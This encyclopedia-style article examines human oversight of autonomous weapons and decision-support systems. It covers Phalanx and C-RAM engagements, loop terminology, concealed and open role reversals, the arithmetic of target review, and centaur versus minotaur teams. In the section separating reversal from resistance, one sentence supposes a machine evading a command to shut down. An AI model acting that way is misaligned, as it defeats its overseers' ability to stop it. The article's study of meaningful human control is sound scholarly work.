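# Reversal of operator and tool roles in supervised autonomous military systems

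## How people supervise autonomous military systems

Armed forces use automated systems to find and rank targets and, in some cases, to attack them. They assign people, called operators or supervisors, to oversee these systems. Both titles imply that the person controls the machine and uses it as a tool. Sometimes there is a role reversal, in which the machine's output determines what happens and the person carries it out. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing what the machine does, what the person does and how much time the person has to do it.

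### Supervisory control

In supervisory control, a machine does the task, and a person sets it up, watches it and may intervene. For example, a resident sets a household thermostat, which then switches the heating on and off to maintain that temperature.

The review *Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) quotes the engineer Thomas Sheridan's strict definition of supervisory control. Under this definition, the computer runs an inner loop in which it acts on the world through motors and other actuators, reads the result through sensors and continuously corrects itself. A person outside that loop gives the computer a new subgoal and gets information back from time to time.

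Sheridan divided the supervisor's work into five steps. The person plans the task, teaches the plan to the computer, monitors the computer as it runs, intervenes when it reaches the goal or something goes wrong, and learns from the result. Planning and teaching happen before the machine starts, and they can matter as much as anything the person does at the console. The Modern War Institute's *Understanding the Counterdrone Fight*, by two American commanders, describes an example from the drone attacks on US bases in Iraq and Syria in 2023 and 2024. For several months, the commanders' interceptor missiles blew themselves up early or would not launch when a drone had come too near the base. Software engineers had programmed this as a safety feature that the commanders did not know about, so people far from the base had made part of the decision to fire. After the commanders learned of the feature,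 they adjusted the settings case by case, and their success rate rose sharply.

### One engagement of a close-in gun

The Phalanx is a 20-millimetre Gatling gun with its own radars that navies mount on ships as a last defence against missiles. Every class of US Navy surface combatant carries it, as do ships of 24 allied nations, according to *Last line of defense*, a page by its manufacturer, RTX. The US Army mounts the same gun on a trailer to shoot down rockets and mortar shells over its bases, as part of a network of radars, alarms and weapons called C-RAM (counter-rocket, artillery and mortar). The gun dates from the 1970s and is still in use. C-RAM fired on Iranian drones at the US embassy in Baghdad in 2026, according to Army Recognition's *US Army C-RAM proves counter-drone role against Iranian drone attack*.

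Martin (2007), in *Phalanx CIWS For Defense Against Rockets, Artillery, and Mortars*, a briefing for the manufacturer, divides an engagement into six steps: search, assign, track, recommend fire, gun fire and kill assessment. First, the search radar detects an object. The computer determines whether it is a threat and, if so, assigns it to a second radar for tracking. On land, the system passes on only objects that threaten the defended area, according to the U.S. Army's *Short-Range Air Defense Operations* (2022), so it drops a mortar round headed for an empty field at this point. The tracking radar then follows the object while the computer calculates where gunfire could first meet it. The system can do all of this without human action.

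At the "recommend fire" step, the computer displays its recommendation and the operator fires the gun in manual mode, while in automatic mode the computer fires without waiting for the operator. The gun shoots at 3,000 or 4,500 rounds a minute. During the burst, the radar measures how far the rounds are passing from the target so that the computer can keep correcting the aim. The computer then assesses whether it has destroyed the target. *Phalanx Close-In Weapon System (CIWS)* (2024), a General Dynamics OTS sales brochure, calls the whole sequence "completely autonomous", which is a fair description of the automatic mode.

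People do most of their work before a weapon fires. They switch the gun on, choose its mode and program the sectors into which it must not fire. On an army base, the platoon leader asks the base commander for authorization to engage, and the crew needs clearance of fires, a check that nothing friendly is in the way. A later version, Block 1B, has control stations where operators can look at a target through an infrared sensor before the gun engages it. The commanders from Iraq and Syria describe an operations room of nine or more people, where officers called battle captains identify each incoming track and choose a weapon against it. They identify tracks mostly from data on a screen, because most tracks appear beyond visual range.

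Operators spend much of their time waiting. Private Dustin Clark, a C-RAM operator in southern Iraq, had watched the sky for months without incident when the system alerted him one night to incoming rockets. Within seconds he had tracked them and sounded the general alarm, according to DVIDS's *Soldiers Scan Skies for Mortars, Rockets* (2009), a US military news story. In another DVIDS story, *C-RAM system protects deployed service members*, software does this work, with a fire-control subsystem that predicts the flight path, ranks the targets and sets off the alarm. The two stories may describe different set-ups, or the soldier and the software may both have had a part in the same act, with each writer naming only one of them.

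### Five levels of control, and the loop

Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist and critic of autonomous weapons, devised a five-level scale in which each level gives people less control and machines more. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, adopt it with small changes to the last two levels. Soldiers and diplomats more often speak of a loop. A person is in the loop if each attack needs that person's approval, on the loop if the person can stop an attack, and out of the loop if the person can neither approve nor stop attacks once the system is running.

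| Level | What the program does | What the person does | Loop term |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Leaves the choice of target to the person | Selects the target and starts the attack | In the loop |
| L2 | Suggests several targets | Chooses which to attack | In the loop |
| L3 | Selects a target | Approves before the attack | In the loop |
| L4 | Selects and attacks | Watches, and may override or abort | On the loop |
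| L5 | Selects and attacks, on goals fixed at planning or activation | Nothing further | Out of the loop |

"In the loop" covers three different jobs here. At L2, the person compares candidates and needs a reason to prefer one. At L3, the person approves or rejects a single candidate.

Amoroso and Tamburrini place the Phalanx at L4 in its usual role of defending against incoming missiles and shells. In manual mode it fits L3, because the program picks the target but a person must fire. A level therefore describes how a weapon is used, and changing modes can change the level. Amoroso and Tamburrini would make L1 and L2 the rule for all weapons and permit L3 and L4 only as internationally agreed exceptions, with L4 reserved for defensive systems. They consider L5 incompatible with meaningful human control, the disputed requirement that people keep enough control over a weapon to answer for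 what it does.

Moving from L3 to L4 replaces the operator's approval with a veto, which matters when the operator does nothing. If the operator looks away for ten seconds, a gun that needs approval does not fire, and a mortar shell may land on the base. A gun that the operator can only veto fires at whatever the computer has identified as a threat, even if the computer has mistaken a friendly aircraft for one.

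An older scale of ten levels of automation, by Sheridan and Verplank, marks the same boundary between its fifth and sixth levels. At the fifth, the computer carries out the action it has selected if the person approves. At the sixth, it informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it". Tsamados and colleagues report that critics have questioned the scale's usefulness and its lack of empirical validation, and that even Sheridan and Verplank themselves came to rely on it less. The phrase about time is still worth keeping, because a person cannot use a veto without enough time to act.

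A close-in gun leaves its supervisor very little time to act. The commanders from Iraq and Syria put the range of the land-based Phalanx at roughly one kilometre, which a missile flying at the speed of sound covers in about three seconds. Time is just as short when a person must approve each attack. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a proposal from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would have Congress guarantee a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal attack, on the ground that an operator with less time becomes a rubber stamp. The proposal exempts time-critical defensive systems, so it would not cover a gun like the Phalanx. Amoroso and Tamburrini also concede that some defensive functions may be too fast for a person to follow. The supervisor's real power over such a weapon is to decide beforehand whether it is on, which mode it is in and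 in which directions it may shoot.

### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

"Autonomous weapon" has no settled meaning, a problem Tan (2026) raises in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The usual starting point is the U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The full definition, which appears in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), includes systems that an operator supervises and can override, so a Phalanx gun in automatic mode qualifies. The directive requires special approval by senior officials for most autonomous weapons, but it exempts such guns if they defend crewed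 ships or staffed bases against sudden or massed attack and target objects, not people.

A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the think tank CSIS. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary to ask what would offset the risks if a revision sped weapons into service, shortened their testing or limited the judgment of commanders and operators.

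A decision-support system gathers information, ranks options or recommends actions, but leaves the formal decision to a person. In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a United Nations research report, Puscas (2022) describes software that detects a target, identifies its type and presents it to a person who decides whether to engage. She does not count such a system as autonomous, although some of its functions are. The 2023 directive covers only weapon systems, which excludes software that only makes recommendations. CSIS would instead treat the software that links detection to attack as a weapon system in its own right.

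Systems that recommend firing and systems that fire by themselves can be technically similar. The US Navy's Ship Self-Defense System combines data from a ship's radars and ranks the threats. It can then recommend that the crew engage or, in automatic mode, fire the weapons itself, with the same sensors and ranking in both cases.

Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems both raise the question of who controls whom. An autonomous weapon openly selects the target itself, and the doubt is whether a person can stop it. When a person chooses targets using a decision-support system, it is unclear how much is left to decide after a program has settled which targets appear on the screen, in what order and under what label. People may also follow an automated cue even when the evidence in front of them contradicts it, a tendency called automation bias. Amoroso and Tamburrini cite an example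 from the British organisation Article 36, in which a person simply presses a "fire" button in response to indications from a computer. That person is still in the loop, because they approve every attack.

The commanders from Iraq and Syria describe a less extreme case, in which early radar software required up to fourteen mouse clicks to examine a suspected drone and launch a countermeasure. They consider this a flaw that would be deadly against a swarm, and they are surely right. Probably few of the clicks involved any judgment, so the number of human actions in an engagement is a poor measure of human control.

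### Which loop?

US policy does not generally require a human in the loop, as Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, although American officials often assure the public that there will always be one. According to an essay in the magazine *Providence*, the only exception is a commitment in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which concerns nuclear weapons. For other weapons, the Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not define "appropriate".

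The essay also objects that the phrase means little until someone specifies the loop. Its example is the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. The pilot finds an aircraft on radar, determines that it is hostile and releases the missile. The missile flies to a predetermined volume of space, switches on its own radar, picks up the aircraft and calculates how to intercept it. The pilot is in the loop if it includes the decision to release, but no one is if the loop is the steering of the missile in flight. The gunner who fires a shoulder-fired Stinger also has no control over the missile after launch. Even with a Phalanx in manual mode, a person opens fire but no one takes part in correcting the aim.

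Soldiers call the chain of functions in an engagement a "detect-to-engage" sequence or kill chain. CNAS (2021), a US think tank, lists acquiring, identifying and ranking targets, timing the shot and homing among the functions that a machine may take over. A loop can cover any one of these functions or all of them together, and Amoroso and Tamburrini show that this choice can change how a weapon is classified. Some missiles are fired in a salvo against several vehicles and coordinate so that no two hit the same one. Each missile appears to select its own target, which would be L5, but Amoroso and Tamburrini put the salvo at L1 because a person had already selected that particular line of tanks.

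They call the British Brimstone missile a borderline case, however, when it searches for targets inside a "kill box", an area that the operator has marked out. The operator has to believe that there are valid targets in the box, but the missile chooses among them. An earlier Brimstone that worked only in this way did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a modification that let a person select the target with a laser.

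The Dutch government defines the loop even more broadly, placing human control in the planning of an attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that this may work for objectives that planners know and can map in advance. They reject it for targets of opportunity, especially when a weapon loiters over an area where civilians are present, because the conditions that justified the launch can change while the weapon is in the air. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College, urges policymakers not to fixate on what an operator can do after activation, and to define appropriate human judgment for the whole engagement. This is sensible up to a point, but somebody always sends the weapon, so under a broad enough definition every system has a "human in the loop" and the phrase no longer excludes any of them.

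The *Providence* essay also objects that placing a person in, on or out of a loop takes the machine's task as given and then looks for a place for the person. The author would instead define the human task first and then ask where a machine could help. Official definitions do not resolve this. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) notes that the 2012 version of the directive referred to a "human operator", while the 2023 version drops the word "human" and defines an operator as a person who operates. This definition ensures that the operator is a person but does not settle whether the person whom an armed force calls the operator is always the one who operates the system.

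## What a reversal of operator and tool roles is

A useful definition of role reversal has to go by what each party does, because a job title does not show who operates a system. The sailor at a Phalanx console is still called the operator when the gun is in automatic mode. Research on oversight has a similar problem with terms. In *Keeping an eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) complain that the field lacks a common understanding of human oversight and has not defined its arrangements well.

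### Operator and tool

The operator is the party whose judgment settles what happens, and the tool is the party that carries out or completes what another party has settled. A judgment settles a matter if a different judgment would have led to a different result. For example, a gunner who decides that a radar track is a friendly aircraft has settled the matter if the gun does not fire for that reason, but not if the gun would have fired whatever the gunner concluded. A machine does not need judgment to take the operator's place, because its output can settle what happens instead.

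A tool can be a person. In *The Politics*, Aristotle writes that a ship's pilot has a lifeless instrument in the rudder and a living one in the look-out man. The look-out sees and thinks, but the pilot decides the course. Aristotle used the idea to defend slavery, but the definition does not require accepting that defense. He also supposed that if shuttles could weave by themselves, master craftsmen would not need servants.

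Automatic looms needed many workers to tend them. In *Capital Volume One* (1867), Marx wrote that a craftsman makes use of a tool, but "in the factory, the machine makes use of him". A craftsman controls the movements of a hand tool, while a factory worker has to follow those of the machine. Marx called this an inversion, and his account is an early description of operator and tool reversing roles.

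Criminal lawyers also speak of people as tools. The International Criminal Court's *Decision on the confirmation of charges* (2008) concerned Germain Katanga and Mathieu Ngudjolo Chui, the leaders of two Congolese militias. It describes a leader who commits a crime through another person and uses that person "as a tool or an instrument". Typically the other person is not fully responsible, because of a mistake, a threat or an incapacity. The court accepted, however, that the person used as a tool can be guilty along with the leader.

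### Open and concealed reversal

In a role reversal, the machine's output determines what happens and the person serves as the tool. In an open reversal, the machine visibly assigns tasks to people. Marx's factory worker is one example, and a gun crew that loads and fires at whatever target appears on a tablet would be another. Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, expect armies to adopt such teams, which they compare to the minotaur, a creature with a human body and a bull's head.

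In a concealed reversal, the person keeps formal authority, but the machine's output determines the decision in practice. The regulations, titles and console look the same as they would if the person were in charge. Sparrow and Henschke argue that the machine is effectively in charge of the team if the person in the loop is unlikely to contradict it, and they suspect that this is true of the Phalanx and C-RAM, which are already in service. They cite general research on automation bias but no observations of gun crews. Also, a supervisor who seldom contradicts the machine may still be in charge, because the machine may seldom be wrong. A better test is what the supervisor does when it is wrong.

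Concealing the reversal affects who gets the blame. In *Who is controlling whom?*, Christen, Burri and colleagues (2023) imagine a drone carrying a bomb towards a sports stadium. A defence system calculates where to bring it down, and a supervisor can veto the choice. The system selects a park because its data show few people there, and the supervisor, in a hurry, does not check and so misses that the local kindergarten is holding its garden party in the park. People would blame the supervisor, although the supervisor could hardly have known better. Christen and colleagues call such people "moral scapegoats". If the reversal were open, investigators would at least know to look at the software.

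### What reversal is not

A fully autonomous weapon attacks without a person carrying out the machine's output. A Phalanx in automatic mode, for example, fires by itself, so there is no one whose role could be reversed. Sparrow and Henschke take a wider view and would count many autonomous weapons as heads with human bodies attached, because people load, repair and maintain them. This seems too broad. A sailor who reloads the gun on the usual schedule is following the ship's officers. The roles would be reversed if the gun's software set the schedule.

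In ordinary delegation, a person decides what should be done and leaves the details to a machine, as the resident does with the thermostat. Delegation can turn into reversal without any change to the software. For instance, an intelligence section might adopt a ranked list to save time and, after some months, stop looking at anything not on it.

Reversal is also different from malfunction. A radar that reports a flock of birds as a missile has malfunctioned, but a crew that notices the error and holds fire is still operating the gun. A reversal can happen even when the machine has no fault. Sparrow and Henschke note that people are especially inclined to trust a system too much once it has proved generally reliable, so a reliable machine may produce a reversal more easily than an unreliable one.

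A machine that resists its users, for example by evading a command to shut down, is a separate problem from reversal. Reversal can occur even when the machine has no aims of its own and only displays a ranked list on a screen. A machine can also block people without resisting them, as the interceptors' safety feature did in Iraq and Syria.

### Three tests

One test for a reversal is who sets the goal. Some theories define control entirely as setting and achieving goals. For weapons, a person nearly always sets the goal. Sparrow and Henschke presume that civilian leaders would set the objectives of a war even if an AI directed the whole military. The test therefore seldom reveals a reversal at the top of an organisation, and it is more useful lower down. For example, a person may decide that a base must be defended, but software may then tell a soldier to watch a particular road until two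 o'clock, and the soldier may not know why.

Christen and colleagues separate two levels of a mission. Commanders at the oversight level choose how to accomplish it, and whoever is at the operative level carries out the tasks. A person or an AI can occupy either level, which gives four arrangements. Most of the debate is about people overseeing an AI. Christen and colleagues propose the reverse for some missions, where a person acts and an AI advises and can veto.

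One party can fix the options while another picks among them. An officer may choose one of three targets on a screen after a program has already discarded thirty others. The order of decisions also matters. When the AI decides first and a person may change the result, Christen and colleagues expect the AI's decision to prevail in practice. In their alternative for the stadium, the software displays the drone's path and the possible crash sites without recommending one. The operator chooses, and the software intervenes if the choice looks clearly wrong.

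*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) reports that for certain tasks, people and machines together are more accurate when the person can choose only from options the machine proposes. A person limited in this way may still be the operator, but their position is much weaker if they cannot find out which options the software left out, or restore them.

An operator's right to refuse may exist only on paper. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists what overseers need for their authority to be real. They need to know that they may override the system, to have training that includes cases known to be wrong, to see the system's confidence and limits when they decide, and to face no career penalty for overriding it. The last condition is difficult to guarantee where superiors measure staff by throughput. Refusing can have worse consequences in an armed force,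 where it may lead to a disciplinary charge or let a mortar shell hit a barracks.

To be the operator, a soldier must also be able to change the result by refusing. If one soldier declines to approve a target and a replacement approves it, the first soldier's refusal has not changed the result. Marx observed the same thing in factories, where the motion came from the machinery and owners could replace workers at any time without interrupting the work.

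The same test applies to a machine that can refuse a person. Christen and colleagues do not specify when a person may override an AI's veto. If the person can always override it, the veto is only a warning, but if the person never can, the AI's output settles every case in which it objects.

The three tests can give different results, and no formula combines them. For target lists, the tests of options and refusal probably deserve the most weight, because a commander can set a goal such as "destroy the enemy's rocket crews" and still have almost no part in deciding which people die.

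### The arithmetic of review

An example with invented numbers shows how to tell whether a review works. A system nominates 400 targets a day, of which 360 are right and 40 are wrong. A reviewer approves or rejects each nomination, and the force attacks every approved target. The reviewer rejects a share *d* of the wrong nominations and a share *f* of the right ones. The reviewer therefore approves 40(1 − *d*) wrong targets a day and rejects 40*d* + 360*f* nominations in all.

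With *d* = 0.2 and *f* = 0.01, a hesitant reviewer approves 32 wrong targets and rejects 8 + 3.6 = 11.6 nominations on an average day. With *d* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.05, a careful reviewer approves 8 wrong targets and rejects 32 + 18 = 50 nominations. The careful reviewer prevents 24 more wrong attacks a day but also rejects about 14 more genuine targets.

| Reviewer | *d* | *f* | Wrong approvals | Total rejections | Approval rate | *d* − *f* |
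|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Rejects one in eight at random | 0.125 | 0.125 | 35 | 50 | 87.5% | 0 |
| Hesitant | 0.2 | 0.01 | 32 | 11.6 | 97.1% | 0.19 |
| Careful | 0.8 | 0.05 | 8 | 50 | 87.5% | 0.75 |
| Perfect | 1 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 90% | 1 |

The difference *d* − *f* measures how much more likely the reviewer is to reject a wrong nomination than a correct one. It is zero for a reviewer who approves everything and for one who rejects one nomination in eight at random. The random reviewer rejects 50 nominations a day, as many as the careful one, and would look just as diligent in a daily report. But 10% of the targets the random reviewer approves are wrong, the same proportion as on the original list, compared with 2.3% for the careful reviewer.

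A high approval rate alone therefore doesn't prove that a reviewer is rubber-stamping, just as a large number of rejections doesn't prove that the reviewer is in control. If the system improved until only 4 of its 400 nominations were wrong, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them, more than the hesitant reviewer approves of the original list.

The difference does not show why a reviewer misses errors. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, turn for this to signal detection theory, which separates two causes. Sensitivity is how well people can tell errors from correct outputs, and response bias is how ready they are to report an error on given evidence. The formulas appear in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026). Applied to the review of targets, they are:

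sensitivity = z(*d*) − z(*f*)

criterion = −½[z(*d*) + z(*f*)]

Here z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, and a high criterion means the reviewer is reluctant to reject.

The hesitant reviewer has a sensitivity of about 1.48 and a criterion of 1.58, compared with 2.49 and 0.40 for the careful reviewer. The hesitant reviewer is therefore worse at telling wrong nominations from right ones and also needs more evidence before rejecting one. If the hesitant reviewer kept the same sensitivity but became willing to reject 5% of right nominations, as the careful one does, *d* would rise to about 0.44 and wrong approvals would fall from 32 to about 23. Ordering the reviewer to be stricter could achieve that much. Reducing wrong approvals from 23 to 8 would require greater sensitivity, perhaps through better information, more time or more training.

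The sensitivity formula doesn't work for a reviewer who approves everything, because z(0) is infinite. The usual correction adds one half to each count. In this example, it would give that reviewer a sensitivity of about 0.74, only because the list contains more right nominations than wrong ones. The difference *d* − *f* correctly gives zero.

How strict a reviewer ought to be depends on the stakes. The best policy is to reject when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a wrong nomination as from a right one, where

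β = (right nominations ÷ wrong nominations) × (stakes in a right nomination ÷ stakes in a wrong one).

The stakes are the value of handling a nomination correctly plus the harm of mishandling it. The first ratio here is 360 ÷ 40 = 9. The hesitant reviewer's actual β is about 10.5, which would suit someone who thinks losing a genuine target is slightly worse than attacking a wrong one. The careful reviewer's β is about 2.7, which would suit someone who thinks attacking a wrong target is roughly three times worse than losing a genuine one. A force that reviews targets has adopted a weighting of this kind, even if nobody has written it down.

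People may be poor judges of how well they detect a machine's errors. In an experiment by Christen and colleagues, participants watched the beginnings of simulated moon landings and predicted whether each would succeed. Correct answers improved their chance of a reward. They correctly predicted the outcome of 68% of landings by a human expert and 58% of landings by an AI. If half the landings failed, *d* − *f* was 0.36 for the human and 0.16 for the AI. The participants did not realise that they had done worse with the AI.

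Measuring *d* in a real force is difficult, because someone has to know which nominations were wrong. An evaluator could slip known errors into the list during exercises. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, by Langer, Lazar and Baum, describes the general dilemma that checklists are simple but may not work, while experiments in each setting take a lot of resources. Even a good score would not settle who operates the system, because a reviewer who detects errors well still decides nothing if a superior reinstates every target the reviewer rejects.

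### A soldier under orders and a pilot with an alarm

When an officer orders a soldier to fire at a bunker, the officer's judgment determines the decision to fire and the soldier is the tool, just as a look-out is a tool of a ship's pilot. This is ordinary command, not a role reversal, because no machine's output determined the decision. The soldier may still decide how to approach the bunker and when to take cover, and is the operator for those decisions. The roles apply to particular decisions, so one person can be both operator and tool within a minute.

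Sparrow and Henschke use the comparison to answer objections to command by machines. Soldiers consent to serve larger purposes when they enlist, and are arguably already subject to the arbitrary power of their superiors. On this view, the ethics of command by machines differs little from the ethics of command in general, though Sparrow and Henschke still find something wrong in giving machines authority to send people to their deaths. For the definition, the comparison supports the smaller point that being a tool is a normal part of military life and not in itself an abuse.

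Airline pilots are a harder case. A collision-avoidance system called TCAS, or ACAS, detects another aircraft that has come too close and issues a "resolution advisory", an instruction to manoeuvre. The UK CAA's rule *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* requires pilots to follow it immediately, even against an instruction from air traffic control, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The US FAA's notice *Responding to a TCAS resolution advisory (RA)* adds that pilots should follow it even when visual cues contradict it. The system doesn't take into account the pilot's intentions or controllers' clearances, according to *Use of TCAS*, a RASG-PA safety advisory for the Americas.

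For a few seconds, the device fixes a single option, and the pilot may refuse it only if following it would be dangerous. This meets the definition of an open reversal, and it is sensible because people set the goal of keeping aircraft apart and decided in advance that the alarm should prevail. After an airliner and a cargo plane collided over southern Germany in July 2002, it became clear that states had previously been giving their pilots different advice on which instruction took priority, FlightGlobal reported. A reversal is easier to defend if the people responsible have chosen it openly, for a narrow purpose, with an exception for danger.

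Pilots do not always obey these advisories, however. Over twelve months in central Europe, crews flew only 38% of them correctly, and 34% of the aircraft went in the wrong direction, according to a Eurocontrol study summarised in *TCAS Trouble* (Shieff, 2020). In most cases, therefore, the machine's output did not fully determine the manoeuvre, although the rules required it to. Not all of those pilots were acting as operators, because one who climbs after misreading an instruction to descend has not decided to overrule the alarm. On some Airbus aircraft, the autopilot flies the manoeuvre itself. The machine then does not need a person to carry out its instruction, so the roles are no longer reversed.

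### The commander who orders approval

Suppose a commander orders the reviewer of the 400 targets to approve every nomination. Both *d* and *f* fall to zero and 40 wrong targets go through each day, just as they would with a reviewer who approves everything out of habit. The refusal test separates the two cases. The habitual approver could reject a target tomorrow. The reviewer under orders may recognise all 40 errors but can do nothing about them, because a refusal would bring punishment and a replacement. This reviewer is a tool of the commander, who can withdraw the order at any time, and not of the software.

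The International Criminal Court reasoned similarly about leaders who commit crimes through an organisation. In its view, they exercise control through a mechanism that secures almost automatic compliance, for example because subordinates are replaceable. Such a leader does more than give an order and "essentially decides whether and how the crime would be committed". A later opinion at the International Criminal Court (2012) records that pre-trial chambers had used this theory consistently and that a majority endorsed it in the court's first trial, but that Judge Adrian Fulford distanced himself from it. The theory concerns guilt for crimes, and following a target list need not be a crime. But it shows that the person who carries out an act and the person who controls it can be different people, even when no machine is involved.

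Whether the commander's order creates a role reversal depends on what counts as part of the system. If the system consists of the software and the reviewer, the software's output determines whether each attack goes ahead, and the reviewer completes it. This reversal is concealed because the reviewer's signature still appears to authorise the attack. If the system also includes the commander, there is no reversal, because a person has decided to follow the list and both the software and the reviewer carry out that decision.

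Marx found the same ambiguity in the work of Andrew Ure, an admirer of the factory system. Ure described the factory in one place as workers tending machines, and in another as a vast automaton with workers among its organs. Marx thought the first description could fit any large-scale use of machinery, while the second fitted its use by capital. He also pointed to the "master" who owned the machines. Workers on the factory floor served the machines, which in turn served their owner. Sparrow and Henschke say much the same of armies. A squad that takes orders from an AI looks machine-led, but less so if a human officer commands the AI.

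Christen and colleagues point out that AI decisions are never wholly independent of people, who choose the training data, design the systems and decide whether to use them. A wide enough boundary will therefore always include a human operator, as with the loop. It is better to start with a particular decision and ask who made it. The commander decided that the force would follow the list, but no person decided that it would attack this house and not the one next door, because the commander never saw the nomination and the reviewer's opinion did not affect the outcome.

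Whether the roles are reversed for the commander too depends on how the order came about. A commander who has had the list tested, knows that, say, about one nomination in ten is wrong, and accepts that rate has made a judgment, perhaps a terrible one, and must answer for it. A commander who issues the same order without asking about errors has also chosen to use the list, but has made no judgment about its contents, so the roles are reversed. Reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people as targets, have raised this question about a real system.

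## Artificial intelligence that directs soldiers

The people who reviewed Lavender's list kept formal authority over it, so any role reversal there was concealed. An open reversal is easier to recognise because the machine visibly gives people their tasks. Software already directs warehouse workers and truck drivers this way, and military writers disagree about whether it will also direct soldiers in combat.

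### Centaurs and minotaurs

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the think tank CNAS, popularised the "centaur" as a model for teams of people and machines. The mythical centaur has a human head and torso on a horse's body. In a centaur team, people make the decisions and machines contribute speed, precision and strength.

In *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare*, Scharre (2015) recommended "advanced chess", in which players use a program to try out possible moves, as a model for armed forces. The world champion Garry Kasparov had promoted this form of chess after losing to IBM's Deep Blue computer in 1997. Scharre wrote that machines can outperform people at narrow tasks, but he called their intelligence "brittle" because it often fails badly outside its programmed limits, while people can adapt. People would therefore command the mission and leave many of its tasks to machines. A statement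 from CNAS (2015) went further and predicted that teams of people and machines, then the best in chess, would also be the best in combat.

British and American defence policy adopted similar ideas. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* (Enemark, 2025) describes plans for up to five drones to accompany a fighter jet. The pilot might tell the drones which way to fly and what kinds of object to look for, but would not steer them.

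Sparrow and Henschke reply that many teams will be minotaurs, with a machine as the head and people as the body. Their argument has four premises:

1. Machines do the mental work of war better than robots do the physical work.
2. Combat is getting faster, which rewards the side that lets a computer allocate targets.
3. Advice that is usually right comes to have the force of an order.
4. Teams led by machines will therefore defeat teams led by people, and armed forces will adopt them.

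An army could thus put software in charge deliberately, for the sake of speed, or drift into it as soldiers stop contradicting good advice.

### Warehouses, trucks and artillery

Sparrow and Henschke's main civilian example is Amazon's warehouses. Software decides which goods to ship and how, and a handheld device directs a worker to each item. The goods have no fixed places, because the software stores them wherever they will be quickest to collect. Workers could not find them without the software, so a worker who distrusts an instruction has no other way to do the job.

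Logistics software also assigns long-haul truck drivers their loads and routes. Sensors report each driver's speed and performance, and the system may penalise some infractions automatically. Sparrow and Henschke write that these arrangements have spread partly because they reduce road deaths.

For their military example, Sparrow and Henschke cite a May 2022 report in *The Times* that compared Ukrainian software to Uber. Such software assigns a gun to each target, as Uber assigns a nearby driver to each passenger. This is thin evidence for a minotaur, a team in which the machine directs the humans, and Sparrow and Henschke say only that Ukraine has "reportedly" taken significant steps towards letting computers allocate targets.

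An example with invented numbers shows why a gun crew might obey such software without understanding it. Gun A needs one minute to hit a near target and two to hit a far one. Gun B needs two minutes for the near target and six for the far one. If gun A takes the near target, destroying both targets takes six minutes. If gun A takes the far target, it takes two. Gun A's crew know only their own times, so they may think the software has made a mistake when it assigns them the far target. With ten guns and ten targets, there are about 3.6 million ways to pair them, and no one could check the answer in time.

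How far the roles are reversed depends on who chooses the targets. If an officer identifies each target and the software only decides which gun fires, the reversal is about as limited as when an airline pilot obeys a collision alarm. It would be much greater if the software also picked the targets.

### Heads and bodies

In 2023, Sparrow and Henschke wrote that "AI heads are still better than robot bodies". Robots struggled in mud, snow and forests, and people had to carry ammunition, build fortifications and clear buildings. In Scharre and Sparrow's podcast debate *AI* (2023), Sparrow said that a chatbot could write passable orders for deploying troops but a robot could not empty a wastepaper basket.

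AI has become much better at mental work since then, which strengthens that half of the premise. But ground robots have improved too, at least at carrying things. In Ukraine, they completed 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, according to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine’s ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026). UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast* later put the total for the year at more than 203,000. Livingstone's *‘We don’t have infantry’* (2026) reports that machines increasingly hold the front line.

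People probably still steer most of these robots, since a trip of almost 20 kilometres with nobody steering was still news in late November, when Mukhina (2026) reported it in *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*. Soldiers had scanned the route beforehand, and the crew were free to watch for mines and Russian drones. A robot that a person steers is a centaur, because the person decides where to go and the machine carries the load.

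Fighting is harder for robots than carrying loads. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) describes a robot assault that Russian drones defeated. But drones also kill infantry, so the defeat does not show that soldiers would have done better.

The premise therefore still holds as a comparison, but it supports less than Sparrow and Henschke need. Although software may be ready to lead before robots can do all of a soldier's work, robots are already replacing people in some of the most dangerous physical jobs. An army short of soldiers has good reason to automate physical work before command.

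### Faster combat

Computer games offer some evidence that speed gives machines an advantage. In the debate with Sparrow, Scharre described programs for the war game *StarCraft 2* whose units dodge enemy fire and are almost invincible in small fights. Developers slow the programs down so that they have to learn strategy as well.

Speed is also a problem for centaurs. Enemark cites doubts that fighter pilots in action would have time to manage partly autonomous drones. If a drone's software quickly listed several targets, a pilot might overlook a civilian aircraft among them. Enemark rejects a proposal to speed up pilots with brain-computer interfaces because this would weaken a pilot's moral agency and a captured pilot's claim to be out of the fight.

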